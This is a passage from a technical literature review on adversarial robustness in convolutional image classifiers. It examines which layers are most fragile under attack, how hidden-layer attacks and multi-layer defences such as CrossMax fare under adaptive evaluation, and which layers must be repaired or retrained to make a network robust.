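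Forty per cent is well above chance but not high. Su and colleagues found clean and attacked images indistinguishable at this depth, so the class-centre classifier probably does little better there on clean images. That would mean early layers identify the class only weakly even without an attack, and the attack barely changes this. Early layers scored higher in standard networks than in adversarially trained ones, but each network faced perturbations designed against it, and Su and colleagues warn that the two numbers are not directly comparable.

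Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear probe to each layer. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on one layer's features while the network's weights stay fixed. They then attacked 128 images with a budget of 8/255, pushing the final output towards a chosen wrong class. The probes lost little accuracy except at the very last layers, which were also the only layers where the probability of the chosen class rose. A 2024 workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, reports the same pattern in ResNet-152 networks trained the same way.

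Other methods of reading a network's layers give similar results. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* reports that a nearest-neighbour classifier is less accurate on attacked images at deeper layers. A forum post, *analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing*, used probes to detect simple concepts such as colour in classifiers based on CLIP, a model that links images with text. The attack changed the probes' outputs only at later layers.

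Siddiqui and Breuel found that attacked images can still produce unusual early features. They concluded that an attack creates new kinds of feature vector instead of making one image resemble another. The ResNet-152 probes support the claim that the attack doesn't create such a resemblance, since the middle-layer features of an image attacked to look like a car did not resemble a car's. Features can leave their normal range without crossing a particular classifier's boundary between two classes.

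### What the deep features retain

Some information about the original image survives even near the output. In *FDA*, Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) reconstructed images from the features of VGG-16 and Inception v3. Reconstructions from PGD-attacked images looked very similar to those from clean images, although the networks misclassified the attacked images.

They also tested whether another system could use these features. They attacked Inception v3 and gave the resulting images to a captioning program built on a fine-tuned copy of the same network. CIDEr, which scores how well a caption matches human-written ones, fell from 103 on clean images to 48 under PGD. White noise scored only 3, so the captions for attacked images still kept a good deal of correct content.

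Ganeshan and colleagues then designed the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) to remove this information. FDA ignores the class scores. At every layer, it weakens the features that were strong in the clean image and strengthens those that were weak. With the same budget as PGD, it reduced the caption score to 5, almost the level of noise. Whether the information survived therefore depended on what the attacker was trying to do.

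The cosine distance between clean and attacked features showed little of this difference. In Inception v3, the average distance in the last features before the class scores was 0.51 under standard PGD and 0.55 under FDA, although the caption scores differed almost tenfold. The gap was wider in ResNet-152, where the distances were 0.49 and 0.81.

Reconstructed pictures are also weak evidence about early layers. FDA removed the original content mainly from reconstructions from later layers of VGG-16. A small perturbation barely changes how the image looks, and an early layer keeps most of the image's detail, so a picture rebuilt from its features will resemble the original under almost any attack. A simple classifier using the same features may still be easy to fool.

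### Robust or merely untargeted

A reading is robust only if it stays correct under every perturbation within the budget. The experiments above used perturbations chosen to change the final output, so the 40% that Su and colleagues measured is only an upper limit on the early reading's robustness.

A class-centre classifier applied directly to the image shows how far the true value can fall below this limit. Its choice between two classes with mean images $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ depends on the score $w^\top x$, where $w=\mu_a-\mu_b$. Consider a perturbation that changes every pixel value by magnitude $\epsilon$. If its signs are unrelated to those of $w$, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. If its signs oppose those of $w$, the score falls by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. For a CIFAR-10 image and weights of equal magnitude, the second change is $\sqrt{3072}$,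 or about 55, times the first. An attack on the output of a deep network may have signs that are nearly unrelated to those of $w$, so a classification that stays correct under it could easily fail under an adaptive attack.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked their linear probes directly at five layers of the ResNet-152, from the first to nearly the last, using image perturbations of up to 8/255. The accuracy of every attacked probe fell to zero, including at the earliest layer. The early probes had withstood the usual attack because it did not target them.

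This result may not apply to the class-centre classifier. A linear probe at an early layer has a weight for every position in every map, and training may make it rely on fragile details that class averages would smooth out. In the two-layer example from the section on measures, the class-centre classifier at the first layer withstood a direct attack about nine times as large as the one that fooled the network. Su and colleagues did not attack their early class-centre classifiers directly, so their robustness remains unknown.

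*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, a study from 2025, presents its early readings as evidence of inherent robustness, but it did not use adaptive attacks either. Its method compares an image's features with the class centres at each residual block and treats the image as attacked if the similarity is too low. It then ignores the network's answer and takes a vote among the second, third and fourth blocks. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

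| Network and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, standard training | 92.0% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-20, class-centre method | 82.8% | 44.2% |
| ResNet-20, adversarial training | 77.6% | 52.9% |
| ResNet-18, standard training | 92.2% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-18, class-centre method | 80.0% | 46.1% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 78.5% | 50.7% |

The attack was AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. It targeted only the original network's loss, not the detector or the vote. An adaptive attacker could make an image that fools the network but stays similar enough to a class centre to pass the detector, so the method would use the network's wrong answer. The attacker could instead target the three early blocks.

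The comparison with adversarial training is also uneven, because the attack on the adversarially trained network targets the classifier that gives the answer. The method selects its blocks by their accuracy on attacked images, and the only attacked images in the experiment came from the test set, so the 44% and 46% figures are probably somewhat optimistic even for this attack.

Attacks on text also leave a trace close to the output they target. Sapenov and Sapenov (2026), in *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, fine-tuned BERT, a language model, as a classifier and measured how unevenly each layer stretches small changes in different directions. Attacked texts gave abnormally high values at layer 12, the last layer, but not at layers 1 to 9. Three families of attack, all aimed at the classifier's output, produced this pattern. It was absent in BERT before fine-tuning. BERT is not a convolutional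 network, so this result is only a parallel.

### Attacks aimed at hidden layers

An attacker who can change only the image can still target a hidden layer. Ganeshan and colleagues describe an early attack of this kind by Sabour and colleagues (2015), which changes an image until its features at one layer are arbitrarily close to those of another image. If the match is close enough, the network's remaining layers give both images the same class because they receive nearly the same input, and so does any other classifier that uses this layer's features.

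When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked a probe at an early, middle or late layer of the ResNet-152, the attack mainly affected layers in the same part of the network. They call this adversarial layer decorrelation. Part of the explanation is probably that fooling a probe requires much less than matching another image's features. The features only have to cross the probe's boundary, and later layers may ignore the direction in which they moved.

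Other experiments found that damage at a hidden layer spreads to the output. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, attached classifiers to the hidden layers of CIFAR-10 networks and attacked one classifier at a time. In a standard WideResNet, an attack on the 17th convolutional layer made the final answer wrong and altered features throughout the network, with larger changes in deeper layers. They also attacked seven networks with published defences, including Mustafa and colleagues', and perturbations aimed at a single early block often made the final output wrong as well.

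The defended networks need a separate explanation, because their designers had tuned them against attacks on the final output. An attack through a hidden layer can avoid a misleading gradient at the output, and the network of Mustafa and colleagues had already shown almost no robustness under AutoAttack. The success of a hidden-layer attack on these networks therefore does not prove that the early block was the weak point.

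The results from the standard WideResNet are harder to reconcile with those from the ResNet-152. The two networks differ in depth and training, and their attached classifiers also received different inputs. Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave their classifiers every feature at every position, whereas Yu and colleagues pooled each feature map first. Pooling discards most information about position, so an attacker has to change how strongly a pattern appears overall, and later layers may be more likely to respond to that change. Neither experiment tested this explanation. The WideResNet evidence also covers only pictures of aeroplanes and the most active maps at six layers.

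Attacks on middle layers have become common because they often fool networks that the attacker cannot inspect. Inkawhich and colleagues (2019) moved an image's features at a chosen layer towards those of an image from another class. The Intermediate Level Attack, also from 2019, takes an existing perturbation and increases its effect at a chosen layer. *NAT* (2025) reports that attacks on a whole layer mainly disrupt a small group of units that represent similar concepts and leave many others unaffected. It therefore targets single units, and its perturbations transferred better than those of earlier methods in tests on more than 40 ImageNet networks. A perturbation optimised for one hidden unit can thus change the final answer of a different network, which suggests that damage at a middle layer does not usually stay there.

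FDA is the broadest of these attacks, because it disrupts all layers at once. With a budget of 4/255 and five steps, it changed the prediction for 97.7% to 99.8% of images in five standard ImageNet networks. So a single perturbation can attack all the layers together. But because FDA also targets the late layers, its success does not show that disrupting the early ones was necessary.

### A defence that combines many layers

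If an attack on one layer leaves the others mostly unharmed, a classifier that consults many layers should be harder to fool. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built such a defence from three parts:

- The network receives four copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour.
- Linear probes read the class at many layers.
- A rule called CrossMax combines the readings.

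CrossMax exists to stop one overconfident layer from deciding the answer. It subtracts each layer's highest class score from all of that layer's scores, so the leading class gets 0. For each class, it then subtracts the highest value that the class has in any layer. The class's final score is its third-highest value across the layers, and the class with the highest final score wins. Suppose an attack has fooled only the last of four layers:

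| Layer | Cat, dog | After the first subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0 | 0, −2 |
| 2 | 3, 0 | 0, −3 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 0, −1 |
| 4 | 0, 9 | −9, 0 |

The average of the original scores is 1.75 for cat and 2.5 for dog, so averaging wrongly picks dog. Under CrossMax, the second subtraction changes nothing because each class already has a 0 in some layer. The third-highest value is 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so CrossMax picks cat.

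With a budget of 8/255, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported these accuracies under a version of AutoAttack for classifiers with random components:

| Model, without adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies at several resolutions | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| The same, with CrossMax over the layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such models combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |

At the time, the best result from adversarial training on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard was 42.7%. The defence also seemed to pass an informal check. Changing a blank image to raise a class's score produced a recognisable picture of that class, as it often does in robust networks.

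### The adaptive evaluation and its correction

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) tested the defence with an adaptive attack. They used Fort and Lakshminarayanan's released code to train a smaller version of the defence, which had 62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. In the first version of their paper, from November 2024, they reported that the adaptive attack lowered these figures to 4% and 1%.

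Those two results were wrong because of a programming error, which Fort (2025) identified in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round started from the previous round's altered image and measured the perturbation budget from that image instead of the original. The largest change was 8/255 after one round and about 31/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255 after 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake. The corrected *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* gives 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

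The defence still loses most of its apparent robustness on CIFAR-10, where it classifies about one image in nine correctly, compared with more than three in five under AutoAttack. Fort tested a stronger version that reads 54 layers and measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under an attack that stayed within the budget. Fort also argues that some successful attacks on this version change what people see. At a lecture, an audience choosing from a few classes agreed with the network that an altered image of a house showed a road and an altered image of the sea showed a mountain. These were only two small, blurry images, so they don't establish how often this happens.

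The earlier stages of the attack help to show why the first evaluation was too favourable. These figures come from the original version of the paper, but the error affected repeated rounds and should not have changed them:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers, applied to the defence | 32.6% | 22.2% |
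| The same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 500 steps helped because they partly averaged out the randomness. If so, dealing with randomness accounts for a loss of about 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on CIFAR-100, and replacing CrossMax with an average accounts for 21 and 12. This split is rough because it depends on the order of the stages and the tests used only 100 images. The remaining losses came from continuing the attack on the complete defence and restarting it, which helps against both the randomness and CrossMax.

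Plots of the loss also show both problems. With the random changes switched on, the loss had many sharp spikes, which make gradients unreliable. With the randomness fixed, the loss was much smoother but still had a local minimum where an attack could get stuck. The CrossMax formula may explain why it misleads attackers. If the true class leads in at least three layers, its score is 0 and a small change to the image does not affect it. If a wrong class leads in no layer, its score is its third-highest value minus its highest. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore raises the wrong class's value in the layer where it is third-highest and lowers it in the layer where it is highest.

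The collapse of the defence shows that its designers overestimated the robustness of the whole combination, but not whether the early readings failed, because Zhang and colleagues report only the accuracy of the combined answer. The averaged copy may have been easy to fool because a few confident late layers dominated the average. Even under CrossMax, an attacker need not fool most layers to cause an error. If the true class and a wrong class each lead in at least three layers, both score 0, and the result depends on how the program breaks ties.

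A smaller experiment by Fort and Lakshminarayanan comes closer to isolating the layers. They combined probes from a ResNet-152 trained on CIFAR-10 without the noisy copies, and attacked the combination with increasingly large perturbations. The last layer alone and the average of the probes both lost all their accuracy at around 3/255. When the probes were combined with CrossMax instead, some accuracy remained at 5/255.

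Layers that fail in different ways should produce a modest gain like this one. Suppose $m$ readings have perpendicular gradients of equal length, and the attacker must move each score by the same amount. A single perturbation that moves them all is $\sqrt m$ times as long, in L2, as the perturbation for one reading. The required length therefore grows slowly with the number of decorrelated layers, to 1.7 times for three and three times for nine. The 5/255 figure may also overstate the gain, because CrossMax can mislead the attack in this experiment too.

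## What happens when a single hidden layer is perturbed or repaired

An attack on the image changes the features at every layer, so its effects are hard to attribute to any one layer. To isolate a single layer, researchers can run the network up to layer $l$, alter the features there, run the remaining layers with their weights unchanged, and observe the output. They can alter the features of a clean image to test how much damage a change at that layer can do, or those of an attacked image to test whether a change there can undo the attack's damage.

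### How far a change can travel

Suppose the experimenter adds $\delta$ to the features at layer $l$. Each remaining layer multiplies the length of the change by at most its Lipschitz constant, so the class scores move by at most the product of these constants times $\|\delta\|$:

$$\|g_l(h_l(x)+\delta)-g_l(h_l(x))\| \;\le\; \mathrm{Lip}(g_l)\,\|\delta\| \;\le\; \mathrm{Lip}(\phi_{l+1})\cdots\mathrm{Lip}(\phi_K)\,\|\delta\| .$$

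A change of length $r$ in the scores changes the gap between any two of them by at most $\sqrt2\,r$. Therefore, if $z_i$ is the highest score and $z_j$ the second highest, a hidden-layer perturbation must have length at least $(z_i-z_j)/(\sqrt2\,\mathrm{Lip}(g_l))$ to change the answer.

If most of these constants exceed 1, the bound is largest near the image, but early changes can still have a smaller worst-case effect than later ones. Suppose two layers remain, each acting on a pair of numbers. One multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10, so together they leave every pair unchanged. For a change made before both layers, the bound on amplification is 100, but the change keeps its original size. For a change made between them, the bound is 10, and a change to the second number reaches it.

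One way to see how real layers behave is the layer cushion,

$$\frac{\|Au\|}{\|A\|_F\,\|u\|},$$

where $A$ is the layer's weight matrix and $u$ its input. The cushion is high when the layer stretches its actual input nearly as much as it can stretch anything. Random noise falls mostly into directions that the layer stretches less, so it shrinks relative to the signal. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) uses this to explain in part why a network can damp adversarial noise. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) applies a similar ratio to whole blocks of 20-layer networks. For the fifth of nine residual blocks the average was 0.20, and for the corresponding block of a network without shortcuts it was $2.7\times10^{-7}$. The two blocks have the same number of layers after them, so counting the remaining layers cannot predict how noise will fare.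 The ratio describes typical noise, though, and an attacker can look for directions in which noise does unusually well.

Li, who used the bound to justify smaller perturbations in early layers, also trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 while perturbing features one stage at a time. Perturbing the output of stage 3 gave the lowest error on ordinary images, and perturbing stage 1 helped less. Li suggests that later layers overwrite the early change, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they amplify it. The smaller perturbations allowed in early layers could also explain the result, since Li's default setting multiplies the size limit by 0.7 for every step back from the output.

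For robustness to attack, perturbing earlier layers during training worked best. In *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, a VGG-16 performed best when only its first four layers received adversarial noise. But both experiments let the whole network adapt to the perturbation, so they show where perturbations help during training but don't show which layer of a trained network is fragile.

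### Swapping part of a layer

Swapping a layer's entire output gives the same result at every depth. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) confirms this in a speech network, where replacing the output of any of three successive stages with a clean copy reproduced the clean scores exactly every time.

Coppola and Lee instead took a correctly classified image and replaced only some of its first-layer maps, or channels, with those from the attacked version. For each combination of maps, they measured how much accuracy fell and how far the class scores moved on average. They used three networks with standard training: a small one for the handwritten digits 3 and 7, a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and an EfficientNetV2 for Imagenette. The main attack was Auto-PGD, with a budget of 8/255 for the two photographic datasets.

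In the ResNet-20, swapping a single map lowered accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. Of the 560 ways to swap three of the 16 maps, the worst lowered accuracy by 98 points, while most had small effects. In the EfficientNetV2, swapping some sets of four of the 32 maps lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. The digit network needed almost half its maps swapped before it failed seriously. The maps that did the most harm alone also tended to do the most harm in combination.

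Coppola and Lee repeated the ResNet-20 experiment with two other attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients to search for a small L2 change, while HopSkipJump uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Combinations of maps that moved the class scores most under one attack also moved them most under the others. With the two new attacks, however, small sets of maps no longer broke the network, and nearly all the maps had to come from the attacked image to cause a comparable loss of accuracy.

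The attacks' different objectives probably explain this. Auto-PGD raises the loss as far as the budget allows, so it can push an image well past the boundary, and a fraction of the change may be enough to cross it. The other two attacks are designed to stop just past the boundary, so removing any substantial part of the change brings the image back across it. If so, the figure of three maps partly measures how far Auto-PGD overshoots. The stable ranking is better evidence that some maps are more dangerous than others.

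The harmful maps tended to come from filters with larger weights (measured by L2 norm). Coppola and Lee suggest that larger weights magnify the perturbation along with the image. The evidence for this correlation is weaker than it looks in the plots, because each map appears up to 15 times, once for every size of combination, and the ResNet-20 has only 16 maps. Weight size alone is also unlikely to be the cause if the network uses batch normalisation, as a standard ResNet-20 does. Doubling a filter's weights doubles the spread of its responses, but the normalisation divides by that spread and so cancels the doubling.

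These experiments cover only the first layer, so they provide no comparison with deeper ones. A mixture of clean and attacked maps may also be a combination that no real image produces, and some of the damage could come from that mismatch.

The opposite swap, putting clean parts into a damaged run, suggests that damage is usually spread out. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes this test in models that answer questions about images, using ordinary corruptions such as blur rather than adversarial ones. Restoring one component of the image encoder at a time almost never recovered more than about half of the lost margin between the right answer and the wrong ones. In one model, restoring the fully connected part of the first block undid most of the damage from blur, but two sites were also useful for corruptions in general, one halfway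 through the encoder and one at its end.

### Attacking the features directly

Kumari and colleagues compared depths by running PGD on the hidden features of adversarially trained networks. At every hidden layer they tested, the networks were less accurate under this attack than under an attack on the image. Across their datasets, accuracy generally fell as the attacked layer got deeper, then rose again in the last few layers. The layers most sensitive to direct changes were therefore fairly deep but before the last few.

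Attacks on hidden layers may lower accuracy more than attacks on the image largely because of how their limits are set. The limits are proportional to the largest change that image attacks cause in any one feature. Image attacks change the other features less, but a hidden-layer attack can change every feature by the full limit. Unless the proportion is well below one, a hidden-layer attack can make most of the changes an image attack would cause, and many others, so it will almost certainly lower accuracy more. How accuracy varies across the hidden layers is more informative, although it also depends on how the limits vary with depth.

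They also estimated local Lipschitz constants by adding noise and measuring how much the output changed relative to the noise. Adversarial training lowered the constant of the whole network but had no consistent effect on the constants of its later parts. This is possible because the early layers can learn to keep image perturbations out of the directions that the later layers magnify.

Kumari and colleagues then built an attack to exploit the hidden weakness from the image. It finds a harmful change to the features, searches for an image perturbation that produces similar features, and repeats. The results were close to those of ordinary PGD:

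| Dataset | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under the hidden-layer attack | Best layer to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.52% | 90.78% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.41% | 47.46% | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.01% | 22.87% | 1 |

Attacks worked best when they targeted the layers nearest the image. If attackers could easily exploit the fragility of deeper layers, targeting those layers should have lowered accuracy well below what PGD achieves. An attacker who can alter only pixels may be unable to produce most of the harmful changes at deeper layers, but the result does not prove this, because the search for images that produce these changes could have failed for other reasons.

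Training against hidden-layer attacks did help. Kumari and colleagues took adversarially trained networks and fine-tuned them for one to five more passes through the data, attacking both the image and one hidden layer. For comparison, they continued ordinary adversarial training, with and without random noise at a hidden layer. Accuracy under 100 steps of PGD on the image was:

| Dataset | Adversarial training only | With hidden noise | With hidden attacks | Layer attacked |
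|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% | 11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% | 7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% | 10 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% | 7 |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% | 2 |

On CIFAR-10, attacking deeper layers brought larger gains until near the end of the network, where the trend reversed. This matches the depths at which the features were most fragile. The exact layer was not critical, though, since choosing at random among layers 5, 7, 9 and 11 at each step gave 53.50% accuracy, about the same as attacking layer 11 alone. Because the fine-tuning also changed weights throughout the network, the gains do not show that the attacked layer was the weak point. The figures in the table come from PGD attacks, which have overestimated the robustness of many other defences. On CIFAR-10,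 Kumari and colleagues also tried three attacks that do not need the network's weights, and the fine-tuned network again did better than the one with adversarial training only.

### Repairing one layer

*DeepProv* repairs a network without changing any of its weights. It records how strongly each unit responds to clean and attacked images, then trains a second network to tell the two sets of responses apart, which helps identify the units that matter most. During later use, it sets units that respond only under attack to zero and moves other selected units to a value typical of clean images. It keeps a repair only if the accuracy gained on attacked images exceeds the accuracy lost on clean ones.

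The paper concludes that early layers are the most effective place for repairs, which is true of its fully connected networks. For an MNIST network under PGD, repairs at layer 0 raised accuracy from 3.5% to 65.8%, while repairs at the two hidden layers raised it to 4.4% and 11.7%. Layer 0 in that network is the image itself, flattened into a list of pixels, so this repair cleans up the input. Layer 0 was also the best place for repairs in two networks that detect malware.

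The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 do not fit the conclusion:

| Repaired part | Accuracy under fast gradient sign method | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 7.2% |
| First convolution | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| First batch normalisation | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Residual blocks with 64 maps | 35.2% | 13.0% |
| Residual blocks with 128 maps | 45.3% | 60.7% |
| Residual blocks with 256 maps | 58.2% | 46.2% |
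| Residual blocks with 512 maps | 11.7% | 7.6% |
| Final average pooling | 11.6% | 7.5% |

The middle of the network gained the most, and the first convolution gained little. The best layer also varied across four other attacks, from the first batch normalisation to the blocks with 128 maps.

The type of repair may explain the poor results at the end of the network. The method takes a unit's typical value from clean images of all classes together. For a unit that detects edges, this may be a sensible default. For a late unit that responds strongly to dogs and weakly to everything else, using this value would erase the information the classifier needs. A late layer could therefore cause errors that this repair doesn't fix.

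These gains also do not show that the repaired networks would withstand an attacker who knows about the repair, because *DeepProv* describes no adaptive attack. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, such an attacker could try to evade the detector that decides which images to repair. The repairs are sometimes specific to the attack used to build them. In the ResNet-18, repairs built from SIT, an attack that transforms parts of the image, reduced accuracy under a different attack, SPSA, from 24.1% to 7.2%. The stated limit on perturbations is 0.3, nearly ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, so the results are hard to compare with those of other defences.

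Labiosa and colleagues found that the best layers to repair in a language model depended on the method of repair. They studied how typos and similar errors, rather than deliberate attacks, affect answers to mathematical word problems. In Llama-3-8B, the errors changed the features most in layers near the output, but restoring clean features helped most at layer 1. For a lasting repair, the researchers trained small sets of extra weights, called adapters, in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Adapters in layers 5 to 9 lowered accuracy on the altered questions by 6.4 percentage points. Only adapters from layer 20 onwards helped, by at most 1.1 points. In Phi-3.5, restoration worked best in layers 1 to 8, but the only adapters that did not reduce accuracy were in the last five layers, and they raised it by a negligible 0.2 points.

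Labiosa and colleagues attribute the contrast to how specific each intervention is. Restoration inserts the exact clean features for one question, while an adapter applies a learned correction to every question, including those without errors, and passes the altered features to every later layer. When they compared adapted and original models on clean questions, early adapters caused the largest total disturbance. A repair that acts only on inputs flagged by a detector, like the one for the ResNet-18, avoids some of this disturbance.

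The success of early restoration may also have a simpler explanation. A language model that writes its answer word by word repeatedly reads stored features of the question at every layer. If restoring layer 20 leaves the stored features of layers 1 to 19 corrupted, early restoration has an advantage whatever caused the error. Convolutional classifiers don't store features this way, so the advantage of restoring early layers may not carry over to them.

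### Random faults in five architectures

Hardware faults provide a comparison across convolutional networks. Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID-DNN*, wanted to know which layers suffer most when a chip corrupts the numbers it is processing. They stored weights and features as 16-bit numbers and flipped one bit in a randomly chosen 1% of them, in one layer at a time. They repeated each test 50 times on 512 ImageNet images and averaged the loss of accuracy over several kinds of fault. The two most sensitive layers of each network were:

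| Network | Most sensitive layer | Accuracy lost (points) | Next layer | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | second convolution | 57.9 | first convolution | 36.4 |
| SqueezeNet | first convolution | 31.5 | early "squeeze" layer | 24.1 |
| ResNet-18 | first convolution | 39.3 | start of first residual block | 15.9 |
| VGG-16 | final classifier | 18.3 | second convolution | 15.1 |
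| MobileNetV2 | 1×1 convolution in block 2 | 20.4 | 1×1 convolution in block 7 | 18.4 |

ResNet-18 is clearly most sensitive near the input. VGG-16's most sensitive layer is near the output, but an early convolution is almost as sensitive. In MobileNetV2, sensitive layers are scattered through the network, and the third most sensitive, in block 14, showed a loss of 17.6 points. Debnath and colleagues conclude that depth alone does not determine sensitivity.

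These faults were not chosen to cause a particular error, and many are far larger than the changes a small image perturbation would produce. Flipping one of a number's lowest bits barely changes it, but flipping the sign bit or one near it can turn a modest number into an extreme one. The size of the disturbance also differs between layers. A fault rate of 1% damages about 94 of the 9,408 weights in ResNet-18's first convolution, but about 41,000 of the weights in VGG-16's final classifier. In the layers' outputs, the same rate damages roughly 8,000 values for the ResNet-18 layer and 10 for the VGG-16 layer. The test therefore can't be used to rank layers by their response to equally large changes, let alone adversarial ones. It is still evidence against a general rule that disturbances do more harm in earlier layers, since VGG-16 lost the most accuracy from faults in its final layer.

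## Which layers must be retrained to make a network robust

Most of the measurements so far inspect or disturb a network after training. Retraining experiments test which layers must change to make a fragile network robust. The case for early layers comes mainly from two sets of these experiments, by Siddiqui and Breuel and by Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* (2022). Both groups concluded that early layers matter most, but their results differ on how many layers count as early and on whether retraining late layers can work.

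### Retraining one side of a cut

Siddiqui and Breuel divided VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 into modules. They reset and retrained the modules either before or after a chosen point and froze the rest. The six modules in a ResNet are the first convolution, four groups of residual blocks and the final classifier. For adversarial retraining on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, they made half of each batch clean, which helps preserve accuracy on clean images.

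On CIFAR-10, a network was robust only if its early modules had been trained on attacked images. Retraining the early modules of a standard network on attacked images made it robust, but retraining only the late ones did not. Retraining the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness and barely changed its clean accuracy. In a ResNet-18, those two modules hold just over 1% of the weights.

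Siddiqui and Breuel moved the split point in ResNet-18 one layer at a time. The first layer brought the largest gain in robustness, and further layers added to it until the gains levelled off after seven. They also compared all combinations of modules. Leaving out the initial modules lowered the median accuracy under attack, and no particular combination stood out.

Late modules mattered more on Imagenette. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest this is because objects cover more pixels in its larger images, so the network has to combine information from a wider area. They tested only a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training with a single attack step and a perturbation limit of 4/255. The second, third and fourth groups of blocks also played a dominant role in that test. Retraining everything except the first two modules still gave poor robustness.

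Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that it is "both necessary and sufficient" to retrain only the early layers, meaning those whose features are not yet highly specific to a class. The ImageNet result supports necessity better than sufficiency. Robustness was poor when the first two modules were not retrained, but the fourth group of blocks is the last convolutional part of a ResNet-50. If that group also matters, the "early" layers include everything except the final classifier. They partly explain the result by the fact that most of the weights lie in the higher modules. The first convolution and first group of a ResNet-50 hold less than 1% of its weights, which may be too few to learn robust features for 1,000 classes. If so, how many layers must be retrained depends on the difficulty of the dataset as well as on where the vulnerability is.

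### Resetting layers and mapping their features

Siddiqui and Breuel also reset single layers of trained ResNet-50s without retraining anything. In a standard network, resetting an early layer tended to raise accuracy under attack. They take this as a sign that training creates the vulnerability and that it is in the early layers. But a standard network has almost no accuracy under PGD, and resetting a layer usually lowers its clean accuracy considerably. A network that gave every image the same answer would score 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack, so some of the increase could come from damage to the network rather than greater robustness.

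Siddiqui and Breuel base their claim that attacks create new kinds of feature vector on maps of the features. They took 1,000 images and chose 100 random positions in each. At each position, the responses of all the filters in a layer formed one vector, and they used t-SNE to plot these vectors in two dimensions. In a standard ResNet-50, the vectors from clean and attacked images had visibly different distributions after the first group of blocks and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained network, the two distributions nearly coincided. They infer that successful attacks on a robust network probably turn one ordinary kind of feature vector into another.

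Two other mapping methods gave consistent results, so the difference is unlikely to be an artefact of t-SNE. It is still weak evidence about which layers make the network vulnerable, because later layers may ignore what is unusual about an early feature vector. The maps also don't include images with random noise of the same size, so they can't show whether the early difference is specific to attacks or would follow any change to the pixels.

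### Every cut in two networks

Bakiskan and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment at every layer of a ResNet with 11.2 million weights and of a VGG-16. They trained the whole network on clean or attacked CIFAR-10 images, then cut it at a chosen layer, froze the layers on one side, reset those on the other and retrained them on clean or attacked images. In control runs that used attacked images in both stages, the ResNet kept between 44.8% and 49.1% accuracy under attack wherever they made the cut, so resetting and retraining did little harm in itself.

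The table gives the ResNet's accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. With adversarial training throughout, it was 48.4%.

| Cut after | Standard network, early part retrained on attacked images | Standard network, late part retrained on attacked images | Robust network, early part retrained on clean images | Robust network, late part retrained on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
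| First convolution | 9.3% | 47.1% | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| First group of blocks | 13.6% | 43.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Second group | 29.8% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Third group | 45.8% | training failed | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Fourth group | 49.1% | training failed | 0.0% | 45.1% |

At the first two cuts, retraining the late part worked far better than retraining the early part. At the cut in the middle of the second group, retraining the early part worked slightly better, giving about 27% compared with about 25% for the late part. The early part held only about 3% of the weights at that point, so retraining a small number of early weights worked as well as retraining all the others.

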